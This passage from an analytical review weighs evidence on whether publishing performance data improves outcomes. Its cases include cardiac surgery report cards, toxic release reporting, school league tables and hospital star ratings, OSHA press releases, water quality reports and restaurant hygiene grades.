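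Regression to the mean must again account for some of this. It should also have raised the death rates of hospitals marked as unusually good, but these rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of hospitals may differ in size and small hospitals' rates vary more by chance. Even so, it suggests that poor performers made real improvements. It does not measure the effect of publication on the state as a whole, since the published reports covered every hospital in the study.

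### Data, pressure or publicity

New York gave hospitals comparable figures for the first time, and at the same time sent those figures to the department that licenses hospitals and published them. Shahian, Normand and colleagues (2001), in *Cardiac surgery report cards*, thought it unclear whether disclosure or hospitals' internal quality programmes had lowered mortality in states with report cards. Hospitals may have set up those programmes because of the publicity.

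Surgeons in northern New England instead shared their results confidentially, visited each other's hospitals and worked out which practices were best. Donald Berwick, who later described the selection and change pathways, helped teach them methods of quality improvement. The region eventually tied with New York for the lowest bypass mortality in the country, according to Relias Media's *Cutting bypass variation, collaborative saves lives*. In the same article, one of the project's leaders said the region was improving at twice the national average. Shahian and colleagues considered this approach highly effective, but conceded that confidential programmes do not improve public accountability.

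Ontario comes closest to separating private feedback from publication, because it introduced them one after the other. A study by Guru and colleagues from 2006, which Campanella and colleagues include in their review, covers three periods:

| Ontario bypass surgery | Reporting | Risk-adjusted deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–93 | None | Starting level |
| 1994–98 | Confidential, to hospitals | 29% lower |
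| 1999–2001 | Public | No further fall |

During the confidential period, deaths in hospital also fell significantly faster in Ontario than in the rest of Canada. Ontario outpaced its neighbours much as New York had, but without publishing any results. This is the strongest evidence that New York could have achieved most of its gains privately. It is not proof, because Ontario published results only after the confidential period. Hospitals may already have fixed the easiest problems by then, and publication might have prompted the same fixes if it had come first.

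Later evidence suggests that whatever reduced deaths in New York worked mainly at the beginning. The state's crude death rate fell by about 7.6% a year from 1989 to 1992, then by about 4.2% a year until it reached 2.15% in 1998, although the state kept publishing reports. Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (2003) compared regions of the United States using Medicare data for 1994 to 1999. Regions with public reports or formal improvement programmes had lower mortality than others, but only New Jersey, the one region to start a programme in that period, stood out for its improvement. The timing fits a one-off gain when a programme begins, but the evidence comes from a single state. It also does not separate the effect of publicity from that of other programmes, because Hannan put public reporting and regional improvement programmes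 in the same category.

Hannan and Mark Chassin, two of the favourable studies' main authors, both helped to run New York's programme. This makes the national comparison by Peterson's team at Duke University more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss Hannan and Chassin's figures.

### The pooled estimate

Campanella and colleagues combined ten studies of mortality, most of them on heart patients, and rated the evidence as low quality. On average, death rates were 15% lower with public reporting (95% interval 8% to 21%). Chance explains almost none of the variation between the studies (I² = 99.1%), and their results varied so widely that the average does not predict what the next programme will achieve.

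The choice of studies is also a problem. The Ontario study counts as a positive result for public reporting, although the whole fall in deaths took place under confidential reporting. Another of the ten evaluated a scheme that paid hospitals for good performance. Two more evaluated the same programme in Cleveland, Ohio. One followed Cleveland's hospitals over time and found that deaths fell. The other compared them with hospitals elsewhere in Ohio. According to the figures Prang and colleagues give, the death rate fell by 0.21 points every six months in Cleveland and 0.18 points in the rest of the state, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

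Risk adjustment can also change the result. In a study of angioplasty, in which doctors open a blocked artery with a balloon, the death rate was 0.83% in New York, which published its results, and 1.54% in Michigan, which was not required to. The difference disappeared after adjustment for patients' other illnesses. If Campanella's team pooled raw death counts, as their reported totals suggest, this study would have made publication look very effective.

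The average reduction was 15% in the six studies that compared the same hospitals before and after publication, and 9% in the other four, which compared different hospitals over the same period. The difference could be due to chance, but one would expect before-and-after comparisons, which are a weaker method, to show a larger reduction.

Leivaditis and colleagues judge the evidence mixed but favourable on balance, with "modest but meaningful improvements in clinical outcomes". Their narrative review did not formally assess the risk of bias, so it adds little weight to the studies it cites. They also note that mortality after many heart operations is now so low that it no longer distinguishes good hospitals from bad ones very well. A programme starting today would therefore have less to gain than New York did in 1989.

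The Medicare figures give a rough estimate of the largest plausible effect of New York's programme. New York's death rate fell by 33% while the national rate fell by 19%, which left the state's rate about 17% lower than if it had followed the national trend (0.67 ÷ 0.81 = 0.83). If the same was true of younger patients, the state's crude rate of 2.78% in 1992 would have been about 3.4% without the programme. The difference is six deaths per 1,000 operations, or about 80 a year. This estimate assumes that the programme caused all of New York's extra improvement, and it includes the effects of data collection and pressure from the state as well as publicity. Publication alone may have contributed anything from none to nearly all of the effect, but the results from Ontario and northern New England make a small share more likely than a large one.

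## Toxic release reports and factory emissions

American manufacturers reported 46% fewer pounds of toxic releases in 1999 than in 1988, according to Graham and Miller's *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (2001). Reported releases fell 37% in the first five years but only 10% in the next five. Progress has stayed slow since. EPA (2023) reported that releases in 2021 were 10% below their 2012 level but 8% above their 2020 level.

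The figures for 1988 to 1999 cover a fixed list of chemicals because EPA has kept changing what plants must report. For 1995 alone, it added 286 chemicals and chemical categories, according to its *Year-to-Year Comparison of Toxics Release Inventory Data*.

Bui (2005) points out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that the effect of the Toxics Release Inventory can't be tested directly, because there are no figures from before disclosure. Plants outside the scheme don't report their releases either, and the law took effect in every state at once, so no state can serve as a comparison.

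The fall has several rival explanations. EPA persuaded companies to join 33/50, a voluntary programme to cut certain chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. A few large plants can also move the national figures. Graham and Miller found that three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the reduction in discharges to surface water. One had closed, one had cut production because demand was weak, and one had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with EPA, none of which is an obvious response to publicity.

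### How much of the fall was real

Companies may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and may choose the method. Reported releases can therefore fall without the plant doing anything differently, which researchers call a paper change. In *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, Natan and Miller (1998) surveyed plants by telephone to find out how common this was.

Later accounts of the survey's findings differ. Graham and Miller (Miller also worked on the survey) attribute half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 to paper changes. But Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, cite the same survey as finding that changes in plant operations and production levels explained over 90% of the reductions in releases.

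Both can be right because waste includes everything a plant recycles, treats or burns for energy, and only about a tenth of it is released. A plant that reports recycling a solvent one year can call the same activity "in-process recovery" the next, and then it no longer has to report it. Its waste falls on paper while its releases stay the same. Redefinition badly distorts the waste figures but probably accounts for less than a tenth of the fall in releases. Some of the rest came from plants producing less.

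Reported emissions can rise or fall because companies change how they estimate them. In the first few years, some companies may have replaced cautiously high estimates with measurements, which would look like a sudden improvement. The paper industry's new estimation methods for 1994 raised some plants' reported methanol emissions tenfold.

Reporting thresholds are a bigger problem. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. If it cuts that other use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, its releases drop out of the inventory and count as zero in the totals.

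Lori Snyder estimated the size of this effect in a paper in EPA's workshop proceedings, *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). She used data from Massachusetts, where plants report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. Plants that stop reporting a chemical can also give the reason on the state's form. Plants stopped 3,758 times between 1990 and 1999 and gave a reason in about a third of these cases. In two-thirds of those answers, the plant said it still used the chemical, but in amounts below the reporting threshold. For the plants that gave no reason, Snyder predicted it, partly from how close to the threshold they had been.

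She then made three assumptions about what these plants went on to release. The percentages below come from her totals for 1991 to 1999. "On-site" leaves out waste that plants sent elsewhere for disposal or recycling.

| Assumed releases below the threshold | Fall in all releases | Share of reported fall that is unreal | Fall in on-site releases | Share of reported fall that is unreal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
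| None (as the inventory implies) | 54% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| Declining at the average rate | 36% | 32% | 65% | 9% |
| The same as in the last report | 31% | 43% | 38% | 47% |

The bottom row is the source of the often-quoted finding that thresholds explain "up to 40%" of the decline. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008), the published version of Snyder's study under her later name, repeats the figure. It is an upper limit, and probably a high one. Plants that stopped reporting a chemical, for whatever reason, had released an average of more than 16,000 pounds of it the year before, and a plant that now uses less than 10,000 pounds can hardly still be releasing 16,000. When Snyder counted only the plants that had answered the question, the upper limit fell to 15% of the decline in all releases and 17% of the decline in on-site releases.

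Thresholds cause larger errors in comparisons between plants. Of the plants in the quarter with the lowest reported releases, as many as 66% would leave that quarter if the missing releases were counted, or 33% based only on the plants that answered. The national effect is unknown. The number of facilities reporting to the federal inventory fell by 5.9% between 1995 and 1998, according to EPA's *1998 Toxics Release Inventory Data and 1995–1998 Trends*, but that count drops whether a plant closes or falls below the threshold.

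Some reported figures may be wrong. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA's pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings. How much of the national fall in reported emissions was not real is hard to estimate from this, because monitors pick up pollution from every nearby source. EPA attributed 41% of toxic air pollution to vehicles and other mobile sources in 1998.

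De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of naturally varying numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who invent or guess figures tend not to reproduce it. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern, which suggests that the estimates were inaccurate, although the test can't show whether they were too low. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the lead figures later became more accurate.

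Currie and Schmieder's results are some evidence that the reports track real pollution. Within a given county, babies tended to be born earlier and lighter after years with higher reported releases, and the link was much stronger for chemicals thought to harm development than for others, a pattern that invented figures would not produce. In Snyder's worst case, on-site releases in Massachusetts still fell by 38%. Together, these findings make it likely that plants cut their releases substantially, though by less than the headline figure.

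### What investors did

The best-known evidence that disclosure caused the cuts comes from the stock market. EPA published the first national figures on 19 June 1989, and Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, asked whether they were news to journalists and investors. He and other researchers used an event study, which predicts each share's return from the whole market's movement that day. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one. If a share that normally moves in line with the market gains 0.2% on a day when the market gains 1%, its abnormal return is −0.8%. Hamilton found significant negative abnormal returns for companies that reported to the inventory.

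*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the toxic release data became public later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This fits the idea that investors punished polluters and managers responded.

Bui found a flaw in the first part of this evidence. The usual calculation treats each company's abnormal return as an independent observation, but all the companies had their event on the same day, so anything else that happened that day could have hit many of them at once. The 1990 release, for example, coincided with an OPEC announcement of higher oil prices. If *n* companies' returns each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

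σ²/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With 50 companies and a correlation of only 0.1 between their returns, the variance of the average return is 5.9 times what it would be if the returns were independent, so the true standard error is about 2.4 times as large. Oil companies that reported to the inventory had an average abnormal return of −0.7% on the first announcement day, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The same correction would raise that standard error to about 0.7 points, and the result could easily be chance.

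Bui corrected for this by treating the reporting oil companies as a single portfolio. The portfolio's return differed significantly from zero on only four of 50 days around the announcements, and was positive on two of them and negative on the other two. Chance alone would produce two or three such days. Oil companies may be a poor test, since changes in the price of crude can mask the effect of other news, and *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) found that market reactions vary by industry. But the earlier studies that covered all industries had the same flaw, so it is uncertain whether investors reacted at all.

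Konar and Cohen's second finding is less exposed to this criticism because it compares companies on the same day, but it has other problems. A company that shocked investors with a high figure may have been overestimating its releases, or its later figures may have been lower only because of regression to the mean. The dirtiest companies may also have had the cheapest cuts available. Or investors may have sold shares because they expected new laws to force those companies to clean up, in which case the laws caused both the fall in price and the fall in emissions. Since every company it covered had disclosed, the study can't show how much they would have emitted without disclosure.

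### What neighbours did

Bui and Mayer compared repeat sales of homes in Massachusetts and found that reported releases had no significant effect on house prices in the surrounding ZIP code. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a price gain of more than half a percent from a large fall in releases. This suggests that people living near factories learned nothing alarming from the inventory.

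A ZIP code may be too large an area to show the effect, since most of its homes can be far from the plant. When a later release added new data, house prices dropped immediately, but only within a few miles of the most toxic plants, so some neighbours evidently used the information. Still, lower house prices do not cost the factory anything, and Bui notes that they might even benefit it.

Neighbours can also organise, and many states passed laws to give them more information. In the same EPA proceedings, Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan examined 11,353 facilities between 1991 and 1997. A larger share of facilities cut their releases in states with their own right-to-know laws, but the link was not significant when the researchers used the ratio of facilities cutting releases to facilities increasing them. Membership of conservation groups predicted both measures better, but states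 with many members may differ in other ways, including how strictly they regulate.

### Disclosure or regulation

Bui's main study compared oil refineries in different states to try to separate the effect of disclosure from that of regulation. Refineries suit this comparison because crude oil makes up over 90% of their inputs, so they can't easily switch to chemicals not on the list. Their toxic air emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1995 while the industry's output rose.

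She sorted the states into three groups. The first added nothing to the federal inventory. The second added softer measures, such as extra reporting, data clearinghouses, education or grants. States in the third group set goals of cutting statewide toxic releases by 10% to 70%. After adjusting for how dirty each refinery had been at the start, she found no significant difference between the first two groups. Refineries in the third group released 7.7 pounds less per barrel of daily capacity. The average for all refineries was 8.8 pounds.

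Targets therefore appeared to reduce releases, while more information and advice did not. The size of the effect is doubtful. Refineries in states with targets started out releasing much more, at 53 pounds per barrel against 32 in states that added nothing, so they had more room to cut. Some of Bui's estimates of the reduction after a state adopted a target are as high as 14 pounds, more than the average refinery released.

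Rules on other pollutants also affected toxic releases, since equipment that removes one pollutant often removes others. Counties that fail national air-quality standards for pollutants such as sulphur dioxide have to impose stricter controls, and refineries in those counties released about 30% less toxic material relative to the average.

The chlorine industry offers a clearer test, because records of which technology each plant used go back to 1976, long before disclosure began. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, report that plants covered by the inventory were no more likely than others to adopt cleaner technology, or to close if they used an old, dirty process. Regulation of the industries that buy chlorine reduced demand, which closed some of the dirty plants. In the same project, which followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants, those in states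 that required a pollution-prevention plan and public progress reports cut their releases by 30% more than others. This result is more favorable to disclosure than Bui's, but the planning requirement may account for some of the reduction.

None of these comparisons measures what the federal inventory achieved by itself, since every refinery in Bui's sample had to report to it. The inventory may also have led to some of the regulation, and Bui thinks its most likely effect was to prompt state governments to set stricter rules. Graham and Miller describe a similar effect in Congress. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies denounced the figure as paranoid. The companies' own first reports totaled 2.7 billion pounds, which added momentum to the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments.

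In *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, Fraas and Egorenkov (2018) studied five of the costliest rules under that law, issued between 1995 and 2000, and estimated that they led to important reductions in emissions from printing and paper plants. But most of the national fall in emissions had come by 1993, so these rules can explain it only if companies acted years before the rules were issued.

A direct effect of publicity is therefore most plausible in those first five years. Graham and Miller describe executives whose overriding goal was to get off the published lists of top polluters before the next edition. Companies could cut emissions quickly by changing cleaning and maintenance or making simple chemical substitutions. Once they had made these cheap changes, further cuts required new processes or products, which may be why the decline slowed to about 2% a year.

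## Comparing places and firms with and without publication

Researchers studying the Toxics Release Inventory had no comparison group. In other cases, a government decision or an administrative threshold has subjected some organisations to public disclosure but not other, similar ones. These natural experiments provide weaker evidence than random assignment, but the organisations did not choose their own group.

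### School league tables in Wales and England

In July 2001 the Welsh government announced that it would stop publishing tables of secondary schools' exam results, while England kept its tables. Pupils in both countries still took GCSEs, so *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) could use English schools to estimate how Welsh schools would have done had the tables continued.

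The change ended only the official comparison of schools, which newspapers had turned into rankings every November. Local authorities in Wales still collected every school's results and used them to challenge head teachers. Each school's figures stayed on a government website, and schools could print them in their prospectuses. Of 17 secondary schools in Cardiff, 12 published their latest results themselves, and the five that did not had below-average results. The study therefore comes close to comparing public reporting with private reporting, a comparison that the evidence on heart surgery did not cleanly allow.

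Burgess and colleagues paired 193 Welsh schools with 193 English ones that had similar exam results, poverty rates, spending and numbers of nearby rivals. They compared pupils who took their exams in 2000 and 2001 with those who took them from 2004 to 2008. They left out 2002 and 2003 because pupils who took exams in those years had chosen their courses before the announcement.

| Paired schools | 2000–01 | 2004–08 | Change |
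|---|---|---|---|
| Average GCSE points, England | 38.7 | 44.5 | +5.8 |
| Average GCSE points, Wales | 38.6 | 42.2 | +3.6 |
| Pupils with five good GCSEs, England | 46.4% | 54.7% | +8.3 |
| Pupils with five good GCSEs, Wales | 49.8% | 54.6% | +4.8 |

Welsh results kept rising after the tables ended, but by 2.2 points less than English ones, where one point is one grade in one subject. After adjusting for pupils' test results at 14 and for changes in the schools, Burgess and colleagues put the loss at 1.92 points, or almost two GCSE grades per pupil in each year group. In *Abolishing school league tables in Wales* (2011), Burgess compares this to getting a D instead of a B in one subject. The share of pupils with five good GCSEs was 3.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, or about six pupils in a typical year group of 190.

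The loss was concentrated in the three quarters of schools whose pupils had the weakest results at age 14. The lowest quarter lost 3.2 points, and the next two lost 1.9 and 2.2. In the top quarter the estimated loss was 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Burgess and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped schools by poverty or by their position in the tables.

This is what we would expect if the tables worked through reputation, since schools near the top had little to fear from them. Parents' choice of school explains it less well, because the loss was no larger where schools had more rivals nearby. Burgess and colleagues also found no systematic change after abolition in how Welsh pupils were distributed across schools by ability or poverty, though they found weak evidence in one analysis of slightly more segregation. These results do not support critics who had blamed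 the tables for segregation, arguing that better-off parents used them to find the best schools.

### Whether Welsh pupils learned less

The tables published exam results, so English schools may have improved those results at the expense of the rest of education. Burgess and colleagues reply that newspapers ranked schools on a single figure, the share of pupils with five good GCSEs. A school trying to raise only that figure would concentrate on pupils just below a grade C, and its average across all grades would barely change. Yet both measures fell by almost the same amount in Wales, relative to how much schools usually differ. This is good evidence against a narrow focus on borderline pupils, but it does not rule out more exam practice in general, which would raise both measures.

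Burgess later pointed to PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that he argues schools can't prepare pupils for. In the round published in 2010, Wales scored lower than in 2006 in reading, maths and science, and fell further behind England. Welsh schools had evidently not made up for lower exam grades with broader learning of the kind PISA measures. But Wales had no separate PISA results before 2006, so the tests can't show whether its pupils fell behind when the league tables ended.

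The other main objection is that the two countries' policies also diverged in ways besides publication. The journalist Warwick Mansell argued in Tes (*It is perilous to say league tables improve results*, 2010) that England also had data-driven inspections, direct pressure from central and local government, and performance pay, any of which could have raised exam results. Burgess and colleagues had looked for such differences and found no major divergence in how the two countries inspected schools. They also adjusted for spending. An English literacy programme for primary schools is an unlikely explanation, because the study measured only pupils' progress after age 14.

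Changes to vocational qualifications, some of which count towards a pupil's GCSE points, are harder to dismiss. England introduced new versions in 2005 and Wales in 2007, and the estimated loss follows a similar timetable: almost nothing in 2004, 2.1 points in 2005, a peak of 3.9 in 2006, and 2.0 by 2008. If the new versions earned more points than the old ones, English results would have risen for a while without any better teaching. But vocational qualifications supplied only 4.3% of a middling English pupil's points in 2006, about two points in total, so they can't explain all of that year's gap. The gap also hadn't closed by 2008, when any such distortion should have been over.

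Burgess and colleagues tried to remove the general effects of devolution by also comparing primary schools, whose tables had not changed in either country. This comparison made the estimated loss in secondary schools much larger, because Welsh primary schools had apparently pulled ahead of English ones. The result is weak evidence, because the primary figures came partly from teachers' assessments, which outsiders checked in England but not in Wales.

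The study covers 386 schools but only two governments. Its margins of error allow for differences between schools and between local authorities, but anything else that affected the whole of Wales after 2001 would look like an effect of the missing tables. The tables probably raised exam results, especially in weaker schools. The size of the effect is less certain, and it is even less certain how much of it reflected actual learning.

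The PISA results alarmed the Welsh government. In February 2011 Leighton Andrews, the education minister, announced a national system for grading schools and said every school would have to publish a yearly profile in a common format. That December, Wales began placing secondary schools in five published bands. It later replaced the bands with four colour categories, which it has since dropped.

### Star ratings for English hospitals

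For hospitals, England was the country that changed its policy. From 2001 to 2005, the government rated every acute hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more general hospitals) from zero to three stars each year. Six of the nine most important targets concerned waiting times. The longest wait allowed for a planned admission fell in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom to run their own affairs. Twelve trusts got no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

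Wales and Scotland took control of their own health services in 1999 and did not copy the ratings. Wales set looser and less clear targets for waiting times, and let some hospitals miss them without telling the public. People in the Welsh health service believed that failure brought extra money.

Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming and shaming*, compared the number of patients waiting at each English and Welsh trust at the end of every quarter from June 1999 to March 2006. They estimated that the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets each eliminated longer waits in a typical English trust. The nine-month target cut the number of patients waiting between nine and 12 months by 67%, and trusts had already begun to reduce that number in the two years before the target took effect.

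The comparison with Scotland supports the same conclusion. *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) found that the regime cut waits of more than six months by about 20% and those of 12 months or more by nearly 60%. The average patient gained much less: *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper and colleagues, 2008) found that the regime cut the average wait by 13 days.

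They also looked for harm elsewhere in the hospitals and found little. English hospitals treated more planned patients, did not cut emergency care, and improved on some measures of quality. Staff did take some patients off the waiting lists, temporarily or for good, so those patients no longer counted towards the target. Besley and colleagues found that, at first, hospitals also left some patients waiting until they were close to the limit.

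All of these comparisons measure waits only from the point when a specialist puts the patient on the list for admission. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of the years 2006 to 2009, just after the star ratings ended. Official waits fell sharply over that period, but the total time patients spent waiting in hospital care did not, because those with short official waits had spent longer being assessed beforehand. Nobody has shown that the same thing happened under the star ratings, but it could not have been seen in the official figures.

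### Publicity or fear of dismissal

Gwyn Bevan, who worked on the hospital study, and Deborah Wilson, who worked on the schools study, brought the two studies together in *Does ‘naming and shaming’ work for schools and hospitals?* (2013). They concluded that Wales's reliance on trust and altruism had led to worse reported performance in both services. In their summary, *The success of ‘naming and shaming’* (University of Bristol), they identify damage to reputation as the key driver of improvement.

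For hospitals, the evidence can't show whether publishing the star ratings led to improvement or whether chief executives were simply afraid of losing their jobs. The government published the ratings and also used them to decide which managers to dismiss. Every English trust faced both threats from the same year, and no Welsh or Scottish trust faced either. Fear of bad publicity and fear of dismissal would both have led a chief executive to clear the longest waits before the deadline. To tell the two motives apart, researchers would need some trusts with published ratings but secure managers, or some with secret ratings and insecure managers, and England had no trusts of either kind.

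Targets alone probably did not shorten waits in England, because the country had an 18-month limit from 1995 but began to punish hospitals for missing it only in 2001. Propper and colleagues describe the policy they tested as closely monitored targets with sanctions for failure. Health spending rose rapidly in both England and Wales, so it can't explain the gap between them, but it did help, and English hospitals might not have been able to meet the targets without it.

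The schools study is better evidence for the effect of publicity, because Wales dropped the tables while local authorities continued to oversee schools much as before. But Bevan and Wilson warn in their summary that publishing better comparisons will not improve services without some external incentive, such as damage to reputation.

England has returned to ranking its hospitals. In November 2024 Wes Streeting, then health secretary, announced new league tables and plans to replace managers who persistently failed. City AM's *Streeting rolls out health service league tables to boost efficiency* quotes Kristian Niemietz of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, who called them "reheated Blair-era reforms". The government has published the tables since 2025. According to the King's Fund, a health think tank, they combine measures such as waits for planned and emergency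 care, readmissions and staff sickness, and place trusts in segments from 1, the best, to 5. The King's Fund argues that patients would find it more useful to know what to expect when they join a waiting list or go to an emergency department.

*Snakes and ladders* (2026), an analysis published by the Health Foundation charity on 19 November, identifies key flaws in the design of the tables. An NHS library's digest of it, TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Snakes and ladders* (2026), reports that the analysis found five problems in the latest results for acute trusts and concluded that the tables need to be simpler and more consistent to give a meaningful picture of performance. If hospitals do improve, researchers will again struggle to tell whether publication was the cause, because the threat to managers' jobs was introduced along with the rankings.

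### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

A threshold for publicizing fines, set by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), allows a sharper comparison than any between countries. OSHA inspects fewer than 1% of American workplaces in a year. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, a policy the head of the agency called "regulation by shaming".

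OSHA did not announce the threshold for publicising a fine, so companies could not aim just below it. A factory fined $41,000 should therefore be much like one fined $39,000, except that it was more likely to appear in the local newspaper. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) used this comparison mainly to study whether managers of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres improved compliance after reading about the fined factory.

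They did, according to what inspectors found at those neighbours over the next three years. The headline result takes three steps to calculate:

1. OSHA's offices applied the rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points.
2. Neighbours of firms just above the threshold had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of firms just below it.
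3. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 per inspection. Neighbours of firms below the threshold averaged 2.36, so this is a fall of 73%.

A press release reduces violations at neighbouring workplaces by an estimated 73% (Johnson, 2020). An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48%, according to research cited in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), so a press release would improve the neighbours more than inspecting every one of them. Johnson's draft concluded that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to match one press release, and the published version raised this to 210. The 73% estimate is the same in both versions, so the difference lies in how he converted it into inspections, and the percentage is the safer figure to quote.

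Several checks support the result. Johnson tested false thresholds at other fine amounts and found no effect at any. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, even those next door. Two regions had been using the $40,000 threshold since at least 2002. Before 2009, he found a similar effect in those two regions and none in the others.

The evidence on injuries is weaker. Inspections prompted by a death, or by an accident that put at least three workers in hospital, were 47% less common among neighbours of firms just above the threshold. This drop is implausibly large, because only about one firm in four got publicity because it crossed the threshold. Even if each press release had prevented every serious accident nearby, the drop would have been roughly a quarter to a third. Publicity may well have reduced serious accidents (P = 0.04), but chance has probably inflated the estimate.

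Johnson found that kinds of violation not described in the press release fell at least as much as those it described. This suggests that managers were responding to fear for their reputation rather than an expectation of more inspections, which should have led them to fix the faults described. Workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong, whether or not they were unionised themselves. His explanation is that workers can use the news to demand safer conditions, but only if they have some bargaining power. If so, publicity worked through workers rather than customers or regulators, and the same press release would do little where workers lack that power.

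### Mine safety records in company accounts

OSHA's press releases gave local people new information, whereas a 2010 US law republished existing information more prominently, which makes it possible to see whether prominence matters by itself. The law required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the mine safety regulator already had the same records on its website. Privately owned mines faced the same inspections but did not have to report to investors.

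*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to report with other mines, before and after the law. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% more in the mines whose owners had to report, and injuries fell by 13% more. Output per hour worked fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the companies gave up some production for safety rather than just getting better at passing inspections.

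The main doubt about this result is timing. Congress added the reporting rule in response to an explosion in April 2010 that killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. The mine's owner was a large listed company, and other listed companies may have reacted to the disaster more strongly than private owners did, regardless of the rule. Still, the result contrasts with the view that disclosure works only by revealing something new, since investors and executives who would never search a regulator's database do read financial reports.

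### Tap water reports

The prominence of disclosure also differed between American water suppliers. A 1996 law requires every community water supplier to produce a yearly report on contaminants in its water and any violations of the legal limits. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must send the report directly to their customers. Smaller ones can do less, such as printing it in a newspaper.

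Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that requiring larger suppliers to mail water-quality reports to customers cut their total violations by between 30% and 44%, and their more serious, health-related violations by between 40% and 57%. Complaints, local politics or managers' embarrassment could explain the drop, but customers switching suppliers can't, because households can't easily change their water supplier.

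These effects are large for a leaflet, but there are two reasons for caution. First, big suppliers differ from small ones in staff and money, so they might have improved faster anyway. Second, suppliers test their own water, so part of the fall in violations could come from more testing instead of cleaner water. Under the rule for bacteria at the time, a larger supplier broke the limit if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. A supplier with three positive samples out of 50 was over the limit at 6%, but 11 more clean samples would bring it down to 4.9%, with no violation to report. Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe later found signs that some Massachusetts suppliers had taken extra samples in this way.

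### Restaurant hygiene grades

For years the favourite example of successful disclosure was Los Angeles County's restaurant grade cards. After a television station secretly filmed dirty kitchens in late 1997, the county began to turn inspection scores into letter grades, with an A for 90 points or more out of 100. Restaurants had to display the grade at the entrance once their city had adopted the rule.

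Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that after disclosure, inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. Higher scores alone would not prove that kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors might be more lenient when they know that one point can decide whether a restaurant gets an A. The study is best known for finding that hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

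Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) overturned that finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended the hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors are legally required to report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in southern California's history had struck before Los Angeles introduced its grades. Admissions would have fallen as the outbreak faded even without the grades, and they fell more in Los Angeles than in the north of the state, which had largely escaped the outbreak.

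Ho and colleagues then applied the same method to other southern Californian counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had changed how they graded restaurants, yet the analysis showed the same apparent benefit. Jin and Leslie had a comparison group and measured a real outcome with data that restaurants did not supply, but their result was still misleading because the comparison group did not share the outbreak. The evidence that grades changed scores and customers' behaviour does not depend on the hospital figures, but Los Angeles no longer provides good evidence that the grades prevented illness.

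The OSHA study is less exposed to this kind of error. An outbreak or a disaster can affect one region or type of company but not another. It is much harder to think of an event that would affect the neighbours of firms fined $41,000 but not those of firms fined $39,000.

### The end of one-word school grades in England

England has long published inspection results for schools as well as exam tables. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, used to give each school it inspected a single overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Parents could understand the grade at once, and schools displayed favourable ones on their railings.

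In November 2022 inspectors visited Caversham Primary School in Reading, which had been rated outstanding. They judged its teaching and pupils' behaviour good but found failings in leadership and in how the school kept children safe. Under Ofsted's rules, those failings meant an overall rating of inadequate. The head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, before the report came out. Inspectors returned that summer and rated the school good. In December 2023 a coroner ruled that the inspection had contributed to Perry's death.

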